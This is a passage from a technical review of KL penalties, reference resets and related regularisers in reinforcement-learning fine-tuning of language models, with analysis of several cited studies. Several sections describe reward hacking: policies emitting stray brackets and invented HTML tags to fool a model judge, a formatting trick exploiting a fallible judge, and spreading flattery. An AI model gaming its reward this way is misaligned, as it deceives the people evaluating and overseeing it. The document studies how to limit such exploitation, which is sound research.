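NVIDIA used a "hard reset", which copied a recent version of the policy into the reference and cleared the optimiser's stored averages of past gradients. The developers reset when validation scores fell sharply or stopped rising, rather than on a fixed schedule, and they often changed other settings at the same time.

Training took eight consecutive runs. Scores became unstable and fell towards the end of the first run. The second began with a hard reset but otherwise kept the same settings, and scores rose again. Later runs included two more resets, added instruction-following data, penalised answers that never stopped, and raised the number of answers sampled per prompt from 16 to 32. The last run doubled the length limit.

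NVIDIA reports that its trained model improved on the starting model by an average of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 54.8% in logic puzzles, 25.1% in science and 18.1% in instruction-following. These gains come from the whole training recipe, not just the reference resets. Some of the improvement on puzzles came from learning the answer format, because the starting model often ignored the requested tags and scored badly even on simple arithmetic.

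The best evidence for the reset itself is that the model's score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply when NVIDIA extended the first run without one. But the hard reset changed both the reference and the optimiser, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

There is some reason to doubt that the KL penalty alone stalled learning. NVIDIA trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The resulting advantages are typically around 1 in size. The penalty's coefficient was 0.0001, and the formula uses the estimator ln(π/π₀) + π₀/π − 1. If the program differentiates this estimator, each sampled output gets a pull towards the reference proportional to

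0.0001 × (1 − π₀/π).

For an output that has become more likely, this factor is below 0.0001, while a typical advantage is about 1. The penalty is stronger on outputs that have become much rarer, and the factor is about 0.1 in size for an output whose probability has fallen 1,000-fold. The updates from good and bad answers also partly cancel, so a small, steady penalty can have more effect. Even so, the KL term can make up most of the loss's value without dominating the updates, because GRPO sets the advantages to average zero within each group.

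### Restarting the policy or moving the reference

A reference reset leaves the policy unchanged, but developers can also reset the policy by starting the next round from an earlier model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared several starting points in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

Iterated RLHF repeats the RLHF cycle with new preference data each time. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for testing RLHF methods. The researchers used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to select the better answer in each pair. They trained a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on these preferences, then optimised the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They used eight random seeds for most settings and four for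 one.

A new round could start from the original model, from the policy at the end of the previous round, or from a mixture of parameters:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous round's final policy.

Setting η to 1 is the same as continuing from the last policy.

Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. The reward model improved from round to round, especially when trained on preference data from all rounds so far, and each restarted policy benefited from the better reward model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero at divergences beyond about 200 nats, but in the fourth, the restarted policies kept positive gold scores even at high divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still over-optimised to some extent.

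Policies that continued from the previous round started the next one far from the original policy. They over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Their answers had also become less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to compare. Runs that combined the preference data in the same way but restarted from the original policy improved every round.

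Mixing parameters gave intermediate results. The average gold score rose steadily over the rounds, but mixing did not recover runs that had badly over-optimised. It worked better with a larger, 160-million-parameter reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might match restarting with more rounds. Restarting has a drawback too, since it discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds and limits its progress to what it can learn in one round.

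The experiment is better evidence about starting points than about references. When Wolf and colleagues mixed parameters, they also measured the KL penalty from the new starting point, so the start and the reference changed together. The penalty also probably had little effect wherever its reference was, because its coefficient was only 0.0001. A divergence of 200 nats, which the policies did reach, reduced the reward by only 0.02.

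Wolf and colleagues also connect iterated RLHF to performative prediction. A reward model shapes the policy, and the policy's answers become the data for the next reward model. The researchers doubt that the convergence theorem for retraining applies, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy PPO finds.

A strong penalty would reduce that sensitivity. Under the formula for the optimal policy, if each answer's reward changes by at most Δ, each answer's log-probability changes by at most 2Δ/β. For a reward change of 0.001, the limit is 0.002 when β is 1 and 20 when β is 0.0001, and a limit of 20 permits almost any change in behaviour. If the reference is reset every round, the effects of small reward changes in each round can add up, so the limit after n rounds is 2nΔ/β.

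### Moving only the reference

Ackermann and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the reference. They continued training each policy from its current parameters whether or not the reference moved. They also made only one update per batch, so PPO-style clipping had no effect and the KL penalty was the only explicit limit on the policy.

The task was to summarise Reddit posts. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries from the original policy, and a proxy reward model was trained on those labels. The researchers compared ordinary GRPO, which penalises moving away from the original policy, with GRPO that replaced the reference with the current policy after a set number of steps. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the gold model rated the policy's summary above the dataset's own.

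| Model | Before preference training | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets improved three of the four models by 8 to 16 percentage points but did not improve the larger Qwen model. With resets, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the larger Pythia model trained with a fixed reference.

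Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and a variant called TR-DPO periodically resets the reference. TR-DPO's developers wanted to counter DPO's tendency to lower the probability of preferred answers as well as rejected ones. Resets made little difference to DPO in this comparison. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose errors a policy could exploit.

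A weaker penalty is an obvious alternative to resetting because, as the previous section explained, n fully converged rounds at β have the same optimum as one run at β/n. Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of smaller coefficients on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and none matched the resets. They also kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient in stages, to β/2 in the second, β/3 in the third and so on, which gives each stage the same theoretical optimum as the corresponding reset. This worked noticeably better than a constant coefficient but still not as well as resetting.

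The comparison has two limitations. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that reset runs need many more gradient steps. They also put the KL estimate in the loss instead of the reward, which Tang and Munos showed can give the wrong gradient. A correctly computed penalty might have made the fixed reference more competitive, or might have affected both methods.

### The gradient-norm explanation

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to the kind of solution that training finds between resets. In a run with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gradient became large just after each reset, while reward rose quickly, and shrank once the reward levelled off. The policy then became less sensitive to small random changes in its parameters, and the proxy reward model predicted the gold model's preferences more accurately on the policy's own answers. The next phase therefore began where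 the proxy was more reliable.

ProRL reset the reference once the reward stagnated, but Ackermann and colleagues found it important to keep training past that point, because most of the fall in the gradient came afterwards. More steps between resets generally helped.

Their theory concerns pairs of similar answers. Suppose the true reward can differ by at most a within such a pair, but the proxy scores differ by more than K, where K is larger than a. The proxy must then be wrong about that pair. If such pairs make up a share P of those the policy produces, the proxy's average prediction loss exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

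2 × [σ(K) − σ(a)]² × P,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts a difference in reward into the probability that people prefer the better answer. With K = 2, a = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013. A policy that settles where the proxy changes gently produces fewer of these pairs.

The argument assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and a measure of similarity under which the true reward changes smoothly. Language models choose among discrete tokens, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. The argument also doesn't account for errors that are the same across a region. If a reward model adds the same bonus to every flattering answer, small changes to a flattering answer don't change its score, so a policy could settle on flattering answers and still have a small gradient. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a flat region can be wrong, although they did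 not see this in their experiments.

### Instruction-following

Resets had a much smaller advantage on AlpacaFarm, where a small GPT-4.1 model supplied the preferences and judged the results. Ackermann and colleagues tuned each method's strength and stopped training early based on training win rates. The table gives Qwen 2.5 models' win rates against the dataset's reference answers.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
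|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty, resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |

Resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest model, slightly worse for the middle one and clearly worse for the largest. The runs lasted only 500 or 1,000 gradient steps, which may have left little time for the gradient to settle between resets. Early stopping may also have reduced the need for resets by ending each run before the reward model's errors did much damage. A penalty on the size of the gradient, without any KL penalty, did better than resets for all three models.

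### How a policy can lose its best answers

A policy can get stuck even if the reward is correct. Huang and colleagues study this in a setting where the policy gives one answer to each prompt. They measure its coverage by

C = the average over prompts of 1 / (probability of a best answer).

C is roughly the number of samples it takes to find a best answer, so lower values are better. If a model gives a best answer half the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on another, C is (2 + 100)/2, or 51.

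Huang and colleagues' first theorem concerns REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which raises the log-probability of sampled answers in proportion to their reward. For any target gap ε up to 1/64 between the policy's reward and the best possible, they construct a problem in which the original model gives the best answer at least one time in six. REINFORCE still needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√ε to stay within the target. During training, the best answer's probability falls to around e^(−c/√ε) for some constant c, which they call coverage collapse. If c were 1, that probability would be one in 22,000 for ε = 0.01.

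The average reward rises throughout. A three-answer example shows how average reward can rise while the best answer becomes less likely. Suppose the answers have probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and rewards 1, 0.95 and 0, and each has its own adjustable score that sets its probability. REINFORCE changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. The second-best answer has a smaller advantage than the best one, but it is much more common, so its score rises more than twice as fast. At a learning rate of 0.2, the first step raises average reward from 0.865 to 0.867 and lowers the best answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.1995.

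In this small example, the decline soon reverses as the worthless answer disappears and the best answer is compared mainly with the second-best. But in Huang and colleagues' construction, the decline continues until the best answer is too rare to have much effect on the gradient. Their theorem assumes exact gradients and a separate score for each answer, so neither sampling noise nor shared parameters causes the collapse. In the same problem, drawing 20 answers from the original model and keeping the best would succeed at least 97% of the time.

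### Why a fixed reference does not prevent it

Huang and colleagues prove that the collapse occurs at any KL penalty strength that lets the policy reach the target, even if the reference already gives good answers. To get within ε of the best reward, the penalty strength β can be at most about the size of ε. A penalty that weak lets the best answer become very rare before it pulls the policy back toward the reference.

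KL divergence measured in this order also increases little when a policy drops a behaviour. Suppose a policy stops giving an answer that the reference gave 20% of the time and keeps the relative frequencies of the others. Its divergence from the reference is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. If β is 0.005, the penalty is about 0.001 units of reward.

The pull back towards the answer is also weak. If the answer's probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.002, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 adds 0.005 × ln(100), or 0.023, to its effective reward. The gradient multiplies this by the answer's probability, 0.002, so the pull is only about 0.00005. The policy's visitation has shifted so far that it almost never generates the data it would need to correct itself, even though it remains well within a modest divergence budget.

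### Why resets restore convergence

Huang and colleagues' remedy is approximate policy mirror descent, in which each round resets the reference and looks for a nearby improvement under a strong penalty. If every round reaches its optimum, the gap to the best reward after n rounds is at most

β × ln(C) / n,

where C is the original model's coverage. For a C of 6 and a β of 1, the gap falls below 0.01 after 180 rounds. In each exact round, the best answers gain on all the others, so they never become rarer.

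A single run with β/n would have the same optimum, but it would be harder to reach. With a strong penalty, each round's target lies close to the current policy, where the gradient is still informative. Resets let these small improvements accumulate. In a simulation of a modified version of the problem, a learner that reset its reference every 100 steps kept improving, while REINFORCE went through a long plateau.

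Real training only approximates each round's optimum, and errors can accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that T rounds still work if each new policy's KL divergence from that round's optimum is at most

1 / [64 × C × T² × ln(eT)].

The final gap is then at most β ln(2C)/T. For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives a best answer at least half as often as the original did. With C = 6, β = 1 and a target gap of 0.01, the theorem requires 249 rounds, each with a divergence of at most about 0.000000006 nats. The half-as-often guarantee then holds for at least 80% of prompts.

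Huang and colleagues show that several algorithms can meet such a requirement in a manageable number of gradient steps. That number grows roughly as 1/ε³ for a version of PPO with resets but no clipping, and roughly as 1/ε^3.5 for a method like the one behind the Kimi models. These results assume that training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features and that the true reward is linear in the same features. Huang and colleagues advise solving each round fairly accurately, which they contrast with the common practice of taking one to four gradient steps before moving on to new samples.

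Their theorems also assume that training uses the correct reward. With a proxy reward, resets would help the policy find the reward model's mistakes as reliably as they help it find good answers, because after so many full resets, almost nothing keeps it near the original policy.

### Why the findings differ

The findings on resets look contradictory until one compares what each study keeps fixed.

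| Study | Where each phase starts | Reward during training | What the study compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Recent policy | Automatic checks | Hard reset against continuing unchanged |
| Wolf and colleagues | Original, mixture or last policy | Proxy retrained each round | Starting points, with a very weak penalty |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Current policy | One learned proxy | Moving reference against fixed reference |
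| Huang and colleagues | Current policy | Correct reward | Moving reference against fixed reference |

Wolf and colleagues found that continuing from the last policy was harmful compared with restarting from the original. Ackermann and colleagues found that when a policy does continue, a moving reference can be better than a fixed one. These findings can both be true, because restarting lets a policy train against a better reward model without keeping what it learned from the old one. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation runs, the reward model never improved, so restarting would only have repeated the first phase.

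The penalties also differed in strength. Ackermann and colleagues searched coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4 for their Pythia summarisation runs with resets, thousands of times larger than Wolf and colleagues' 0.0001. Reward scales differ between experiments, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But after a reset, a strong penalty holds the policy near the new reference, while a very weak one mostly lets it keep moving. The quality of the proxy may matter too, since Wolf and colleagues' reward models were much smaller and learned from far fewer comparisons.

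Ackermann et al. and Huang et al. agree that a weak KL penalty towards the original reference can't replace resets, but they explain this differently. One explanation is that resets lead the policy to regions where the proxy is accurate, and the other is that resets preserve the answers the policy needs to learn from. Measuring both the proxy's accuracy and how often the policy gives the answers that the gold model scores highest would help to distinguish these explanations.

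### Judges that do not respond

In all four studies, the standard of success stays the same whatever the policy does. NVIDIA's checking programs don't start passing a wrong answer because a model repeats it, and the gold reward models score responses the same way in every round. The experiments therefore test over-optimisation and learning speed under visitation shift, but not response shift.

With only one change, Wolf and colleagues' design could measure how far the gold model's preferences move under each choice of starting point and reference. After each round, the researchers would update those preferences in response to the answers the model had just judged, as users might update theirs.

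Restarting from the original policy might look much less safe in such a test, because users would keep the tastes they acquired in earlier rounds. Suppose users initially give flattery a bonus of 1, and each round permanently raises that bonus by a fifth of flattery's gain in log-odds over the original policy. If every round starts from the original policy and uses it as the reference, with a β of 1, the gain equals the bonus, so the bonus grows by 20% a round. Flattery starts at 0.1% of answers and reaches 2% in the seventh round and 98% in the fourteenth.

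## What do these limits cost, and what are the alternatives?

A limit on KL divergence restricts helpful changes as well as harmful ones, so whether it is worth using depends largely on how easily the policy can exploit its reward.

### How a penalty preserves the reference's mistakes

Suppose a checker sorts every answer to a question into right and wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the KL divergence between the two policies into three parts, which compare the shares of right and wrong answers, the mix of right answers, and the mix of wrong answers. The first part is the minimum divergence given earlier for changing how often a behaviour occurs, where the behaviour is giving a wrong answer.

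The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference's error rate, and the pull gets stronger as the two rates separate. The slope of the KL divergence between the two error rates, with respect to the policy's rate, is the log-odds of a wrong answer under the policy minus the log-odds under the reference. This slope is zero when the rates match. If training has cut wrong answers from 80% to 20%, removing another percentage point adds about 0.028 nats to the divergence.

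This limit matters most on hard questions. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). With β at 0.2, that factor is 148. A success rate of 50% under the reference then rises to 99%, but a rate of 1% rises only to 60%, and a rate of 0.01% to 1.5%.

### Rule-based rewards and model judges

Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without a KL penalty on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In one version, a rule awarded up to 2 points by comparing the final answer with the correct one. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and access to the correct answer awarded up to 2 points for the policy's response. Both versions gave up to 3 more points for formatting. The table shows accuracy on test problems, with standard deviations over three runs for the smaller policy.

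| Training | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 72.9% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 72.4% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 ± 1.0% | 75.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by about 8 percentage points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. With the judge, the larger policy did far worse after training without a penalty than it had before training. Ackermann and colleagues found that policies trained without a penalty produced excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which fooled the judge.

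The evidence is weaker than the largest contrast suggests. The smaller policy's gain from the penalty under the judge is within the variation between runs, and the larger policy's results have no error estimates. Ackermann and colleagues also fixed β at 0.05 without tuning it for these tasks, so a different value might have reduced the penalty's harm under the rule or increased its benefit under the judge.

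Under the rule, the penalty probably did its harm during training, since it is too weak to change the optimal policy much. At a β of 0.05, an advantage of 2 points multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁴⁰, which outweighs almost any starting odds. But the policy has to reach that optimum through many small updates, and the penalty opposes each move away from the reference.

A simple example shows why reward quality matters so much. Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 40% of the time, and one in 10,000 of its answers is wrong but uses a formatting trick. Correct answers score 1 and ordinary wrong answers score 0. A reliable checker also scores the trick answers 0, but a judge scores them 1.2. The table shows the optimal policy at several penalty strengths.

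| β | Correct answers, reliable checker | Correct answers, fallible judge | Average score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 98.7% | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 15% | 1.17 |

With the reliable checker, a weaker penalty never reduces accuracy. With the judge, a moderate penalty prevents a collapse with almost no loss of accuracy, because correct answers are common under the reference policy and the trick is rare. If correct answers were as rare as the trick, no penalty strength could make them more likely than the trick.

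### What published recipes do

Several recent training recipes have dropped the KL penalty to a fixed reference, mostly for tasks whose answers a program can check. *GLM-4.5* (2025) leaves the KL term out of its reasoning training without giving a reason. It notes that rewards for such tasks are usually precise. Its training objective for web-search and coding agents has no KL term either.

*Olmo 3* (2025) removes the KL penalty to allow less restricted updates, citing GLM-4.5 as one precedent. It reports that the removal caused neither over-optimisation nor unstable training. It still uses clipping, but sets the upper bound slightly further out than the lower one so that a token can gain more probability in one update.

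Memory can also be a reason to drop the KL penalty. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, explain that standard RLHF with PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a network that estimates future reward. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter reference takes 16 gigabytes. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics problems, omits the penalty because the policy and reference together did not fit on its developers' two GPUs, so the omission is not evidence about whether the penalty would have helped.

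Ackermann and colleagues cite Kimi K2 as a model whose developers kept the KL penalty for training stability. But K2 used the variant of policy mirror descent described earlier, in which the penalty limits each step, so K2 isn't evidence that a fixed reference is useful.

Step limits can matter even when the reward is exact. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch using GRPO with a penalty of 0.04 per nat of KL divergence from the policy that generated the samples. When the reward came only at the end of a task and was rarely positive, removing this penalty made the error rise during training. These experiments reused each batch several times, so the policy could move far from the one that generated the batch.

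For tasks that no program can fully check, developers can also try to make the reward harder to exploit. GLM-4.5's instruction-following stage combined feedback from fixed rules, a learned reward model and a model that critiques answers. Scores on a separate benchmark rose along with the reward, and GLM-4.5's developers saw no clear reward hacking in roughly the first 1,000 steps. The policy might still find an exploit later or on tasks the benchmark doesn't cover.

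### Retaining earlier abilities

A penalty can be useful even when the reward has no errors, because learning a new task may damage abilities the model already had. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) analyse this in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, using a model that produces an old behaviour with probability w and a new one with probability 1 − w. The designer wants to keep the old behaviour's probability at α.

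Suppose the two behaviours never produce the same output. Training the model to imitate examples of only the new behaviour then minimises

ln[1/(1 − w)] + the error in the new behaviour.

The first term is smallest when w is zero. Training therefore removes the old behaviour, even if the model had learned it perfectly, because no example reinforces it.

Reinforcement learning that minimises KL(model, target) works differently if the target includes both behaviours, because the divergence then includes a term that compares their shares in the model and the target, like the term for right and wrong answers. This term is smallest when the old behaviour's share in the model, w, equals its share in the target, α. For example, if α is 0.3 and w has fallen to 0.05, the term is 0.20 nats, and minimising it raises w.

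A behaviour's content can drift even if the behaviour keeps its share. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan model an old and a new behaviour as normal distributions with the same spread. They show that learning the new one disturbs the old one only through the overlap between them, which is at most proportional to exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the means in standard deviations. This factor is 0.61 at a distance of 2 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8, so learning a very different behaviour causes little drift.

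A KL penalty gives this protection only if it is strong enough to keep the old behaviour in the target. Under a penalised reward, the target is the reference reweighted by exp(r/β). If the reference produces the old and new behaviours equally often and the new one earns 1 more in reward, the old one makes up 27% of the target at a β of 1 but only 0.7% at a β of 0.2. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find that TTT-Discover, a recent method, can lose the old behaviour completely if its KL penalty is too weak. Another recent method, OAPL, can retain only behaviours that its frozen reference already has.

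Visitation shift makes forgetting worse because a policy that rarely produces an old behaviour also rarely generates data about it. If the behaviour appears in 1% of samples, 53% of 64-sample batches contain no example of it. Replay can prevent this by adding old examples to the batch, and it leaves the reinforcement-learning objective unchanged if those examples are weighted correctly. But in plain imitation, replay changes the objective, and the old behaviour settles at whatever share the developer gives it in the training data.

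The analysis covers a simple mixture, not a neural network that answers many kinds of prompts. The new training set often lacks prompts that use the model's old abilities. For example, a penalty averaged over mathematics problems does not measure changes in the model's answers to legal questions.

### Penalising only the mix of correct answers

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a narrower penalty, CoKL, that aims to preserve plasticity, the ability to keep learning new tasks. CoKL uses a checker to separate correct answers from incorrect ones and penalises only changes in the mix of correct answers. The policy can increase the total share of correct answers, or change its wrong answers, without penalty.

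Suppose the reference policy solves a problem by one valid method in 6% of its answers, by another in 2%, and gets the other 92% wrong. The best policy under CoKL always answers correctly, using the first method 75% of the time and the second 25%. An ordinary KL penalty would keep the same three-to-one ratio, but at a β of 0.5 it would leave 61% of the answers wrong. The paper proves that if the reference gives any wrong answers, the optimal policy under an ordinary penalty does too, whichever direction of the KL divergence is used.

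CoKL reverses the usual order and measures KL(reference, policy), which penalises the loss of a valid method more heavily. If the second method's share of correct answers falls from 25% to 0.1%, this divergence is 1.17 nats. In the usual order it is 0.28 nats, and would reach only 0.29 if the method disappeared.

Before training, CoKL samples the reference model's answers to a separate set of prompts and stores the correct ones. During training, it raises the probability of the stored answers and applies a correction, based on the policy's own correct answers, so that the penalty doesn't favour a higher total share of correct answers. If a batch contains no correct answers from the policy, there is no correction, and the policy is drawn more strongly towards the stored answers.

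Because the stored prompts can come from earlier tasks, CoKL can protect abilities that the new task's prompts don't exercise. Its developers report that it balances learning and retention better than existing penalties, both in simulations and when training language models on successive tasks. However, the method needs a reliable checker. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, the policy can produce more of them without a penalty, as long as the mix of accepted answers stays the same.

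### Choosing the strength of a limit

Developers can choose β by training with several values and comparing the results. If they compare proxy scores, a weak penalty usually looks best. Under the formula for the optimal policy, the average proxy reward changes with 1/β at a rate equal to

the variance of the proxy reward under that policy.

As the KL penalty weakens, the optimal policy's average proxy reward changes at a rate equal to the proxy reward's variance, which is never negative, so the average never falls. The average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true and proxy rewards. It rises while higher proxy scores go with better outcomes and falls once they go with worse ones.

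In the example with the fallible judge, accuracy peaks at a β of about 0.12, but the judge's average score keeps rising as β falls further. Finding the peak would therefore require reliable labels on the policy's own answers, possibly many. At the best β, the trick appears in about one answer in 700, so a developer would need roughly 2,200 random labels for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

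The size of a KL limit in nats is a poor guide to what changes it allows. Suppose an answer contains ten places where the reference policy is equally likely to use either of two synonyms. A policy that always chooses the first synonym has a KL divergence of about 6.9 nats from the reference, although the meaning is unchanged. The divergence is also about 6.9 nats for a policy that always gives a harmful answer the reference gives once in 1,000 attempts.

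The effect of a given β also depends on the reward scale, as the earlier coin example showed. With the 5-point reward in the GSM8K experiments and a β of 0.05, gaining the full 5 points could offset the penalty for 100 nats of divergence. A cap on the divergence of a whole answer allows less divergence per token as answers get longer, which can happen when a model learns to reason in more steps.

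Developers can adjust the strength of a KL penalty during training. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train image generators with a moving reference and a separate KL penalty towards the original model. They adapt this penalty to the reward so that it allows fast learning early on and limits reward exploitation later. Ackermann and colleagues used the opposite schedule, weakening the penalty in stages, and compared it with reference resets.

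Zhu and colleagues report less reward hacking, measured by preference scores they did not use in training. Their method combines several changes, so the result doesn't show how much the adaptive penalty contributed. An adaptive rule based on the proxy score also has a basic weakness, because the score can rise through either real progress or exploitation.

### What the alternatives restrict

Other methods restrict different quantities, and none of them limits every route by which a policy can shift its data.

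| Method | What it restricts | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty to a fixed reference | Average log-ratio of answer probabilities | Rare answers, and users' tastes |
| CoKL | Mix of accepted answers | Share of accepted answers, and all wrong answers |
| Gradient regularisation | Sensitivity of the proxy reward to the policy's parameters | Distance from the reference |
| Refreshed reward models | Gap between the reward model's data and the policy's answers | The policy and the labellers |
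| Chi-squared penalty on answers | Large increases in the frequency of rare answers | Users' tastes |
| Monitoring with a halt | Measured features of the data | Unmeasured features, and anything that changes before the halt |

### Gradient regularisation

Gradient regularisation penalises the squared size of the reward's gradient instead of the distance from a reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the success of reference resets to reaching flatter regions, and they propose gradient regularisation as a more direct way to reach them.

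Calculating the effect of this penalty exactly would require second derivatives. Ackermann and colleagues instead compute the gradient, move the parameters a small distance along it and compute it again, using the same sampled answers both times. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the distance, approximates how quickly the gradient changes in that direction. On MATH, a larger set of mathematics problems, this method raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

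In the GSM8K experiments, gradient regularisation beat both the KL penalty and unpenalised training in all four settings. The comparison somewhat favours gradient regularisation, because Ackermann and colleagues tried two learning rates for it and for unpenalised training but do not report doing so for the KL penalty. On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularisation had win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% for the three model sizes, 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points higher than with a fixed-reference KL penalty.

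Gradient regularisation also helped when a policy neglected hard problems. On MATH, accuracy on the hardest group of questions started at 11.7%. Without regularisation, it rose to 15.2% after 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With regularisation, it ended at 16.2%. Overall accuracy was 57.6% with regularisation and 54.8% without it.

If the reward is wrong in a flat region, the penalty could even encourage reward hacking. Suppose a policy learns to fool a judge so reliably that every answer receives full marks. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so every advantage is zero and the reward gradient vanishes. The gradient would also vanish if every answer were correct. Ackermann and colleagues therefore warn that monitoring the gradient's size could mislead developers.

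The method also doesn't limit how far the policy moves. Even if the proxy stays accurate, the policy may end up in very different situations or change what its users want.

### Chi-squared penalties on answers

A chi-squared penalty stays closer to the original idea of a reference limit. Laidlaw and colleagues applied one to occupancies, but a developer can also apply it directly to answers. With a penalty of (β/2) × χ², which is close to β × KL for small changes, the optimal policy is

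π(y) = π₀(y) × max{0, [r(y) − λ]/β},

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer's probability now grows in proportion to its reward above a threshold, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

This makes a large difference for rare exploits. A one-in-a-million answer that scores 13.8β above all others reaches a probability of 50% under the KL penalty but only 0.0015% under this penalty. In the judge example with a β of 0.02, the trick falls from 85% of answers to 0.12%, and nearly all the other answers are correct. The trick makes up all the answers only when β is as low as 0.00002.

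The same property slows the discovery of good but rare answers. Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly once in 100 attempts. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a β of 0.2, the optimal policy answers correctly 6% of the time under the chi-squared penalty and 60% under the KL penalty. A developer has to decide whether rare, high-scoring answers are more likely to be discoveries or mistakes, because the divergence alone cannot distinguish them.

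### Refreshed reward models and direct monitoring

An alternative is to let the policy move freely and update the reward model with labels on the current policy's answers. These labels can reveal exploits that were absent from the original data, but Ackermann and colleagues point out that collecting them repeatedly can be costly. Updating the reward model can also make response shift worse, as the earlier flattery example showed.

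A developer can detect response shift by monitoring the data directly, and halt training when the data shift too far. Useful measurements might include the topics of users' prompts, the mix of users who stay, and ratings of a fixed set of stored answers. Ratings of stored answers are especially informative about taste. If users start to rate the same plain answer lower than before, the change must come from the users or the way they give ratings.

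A change over time may have nothing to do with the policy, so the developer also needs a comparison group that keeps using an earlier version. Suppose a topic makes up 10% of prompts in that group and 12% in the group with the new policy. Detecting the difference at three standard errors takes about 4,400 independent prompts per group. The comparison will underestimate the policy's influence if people in the two groups affect each other.

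Rare changes are harder to detect from random samples. GLM-4.5's developers had a similar problem with faults such as mixed languages and excessive repetition, which often appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs. They collected prompts likely to trigger these faults and trained on those. Collecting such prompts could also help with monitoring, but only for problems developers already know to look for.

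A halt must also cover the deployed policy. In the earlier news-feed example, users' tastes moved steadily even though the policy never changed after deployment, so freezing its parameters would not have stopped the shift. The developer would have to withdraw the policy or return to an earlier one, and the data would recover only if users' tastes shifted back.
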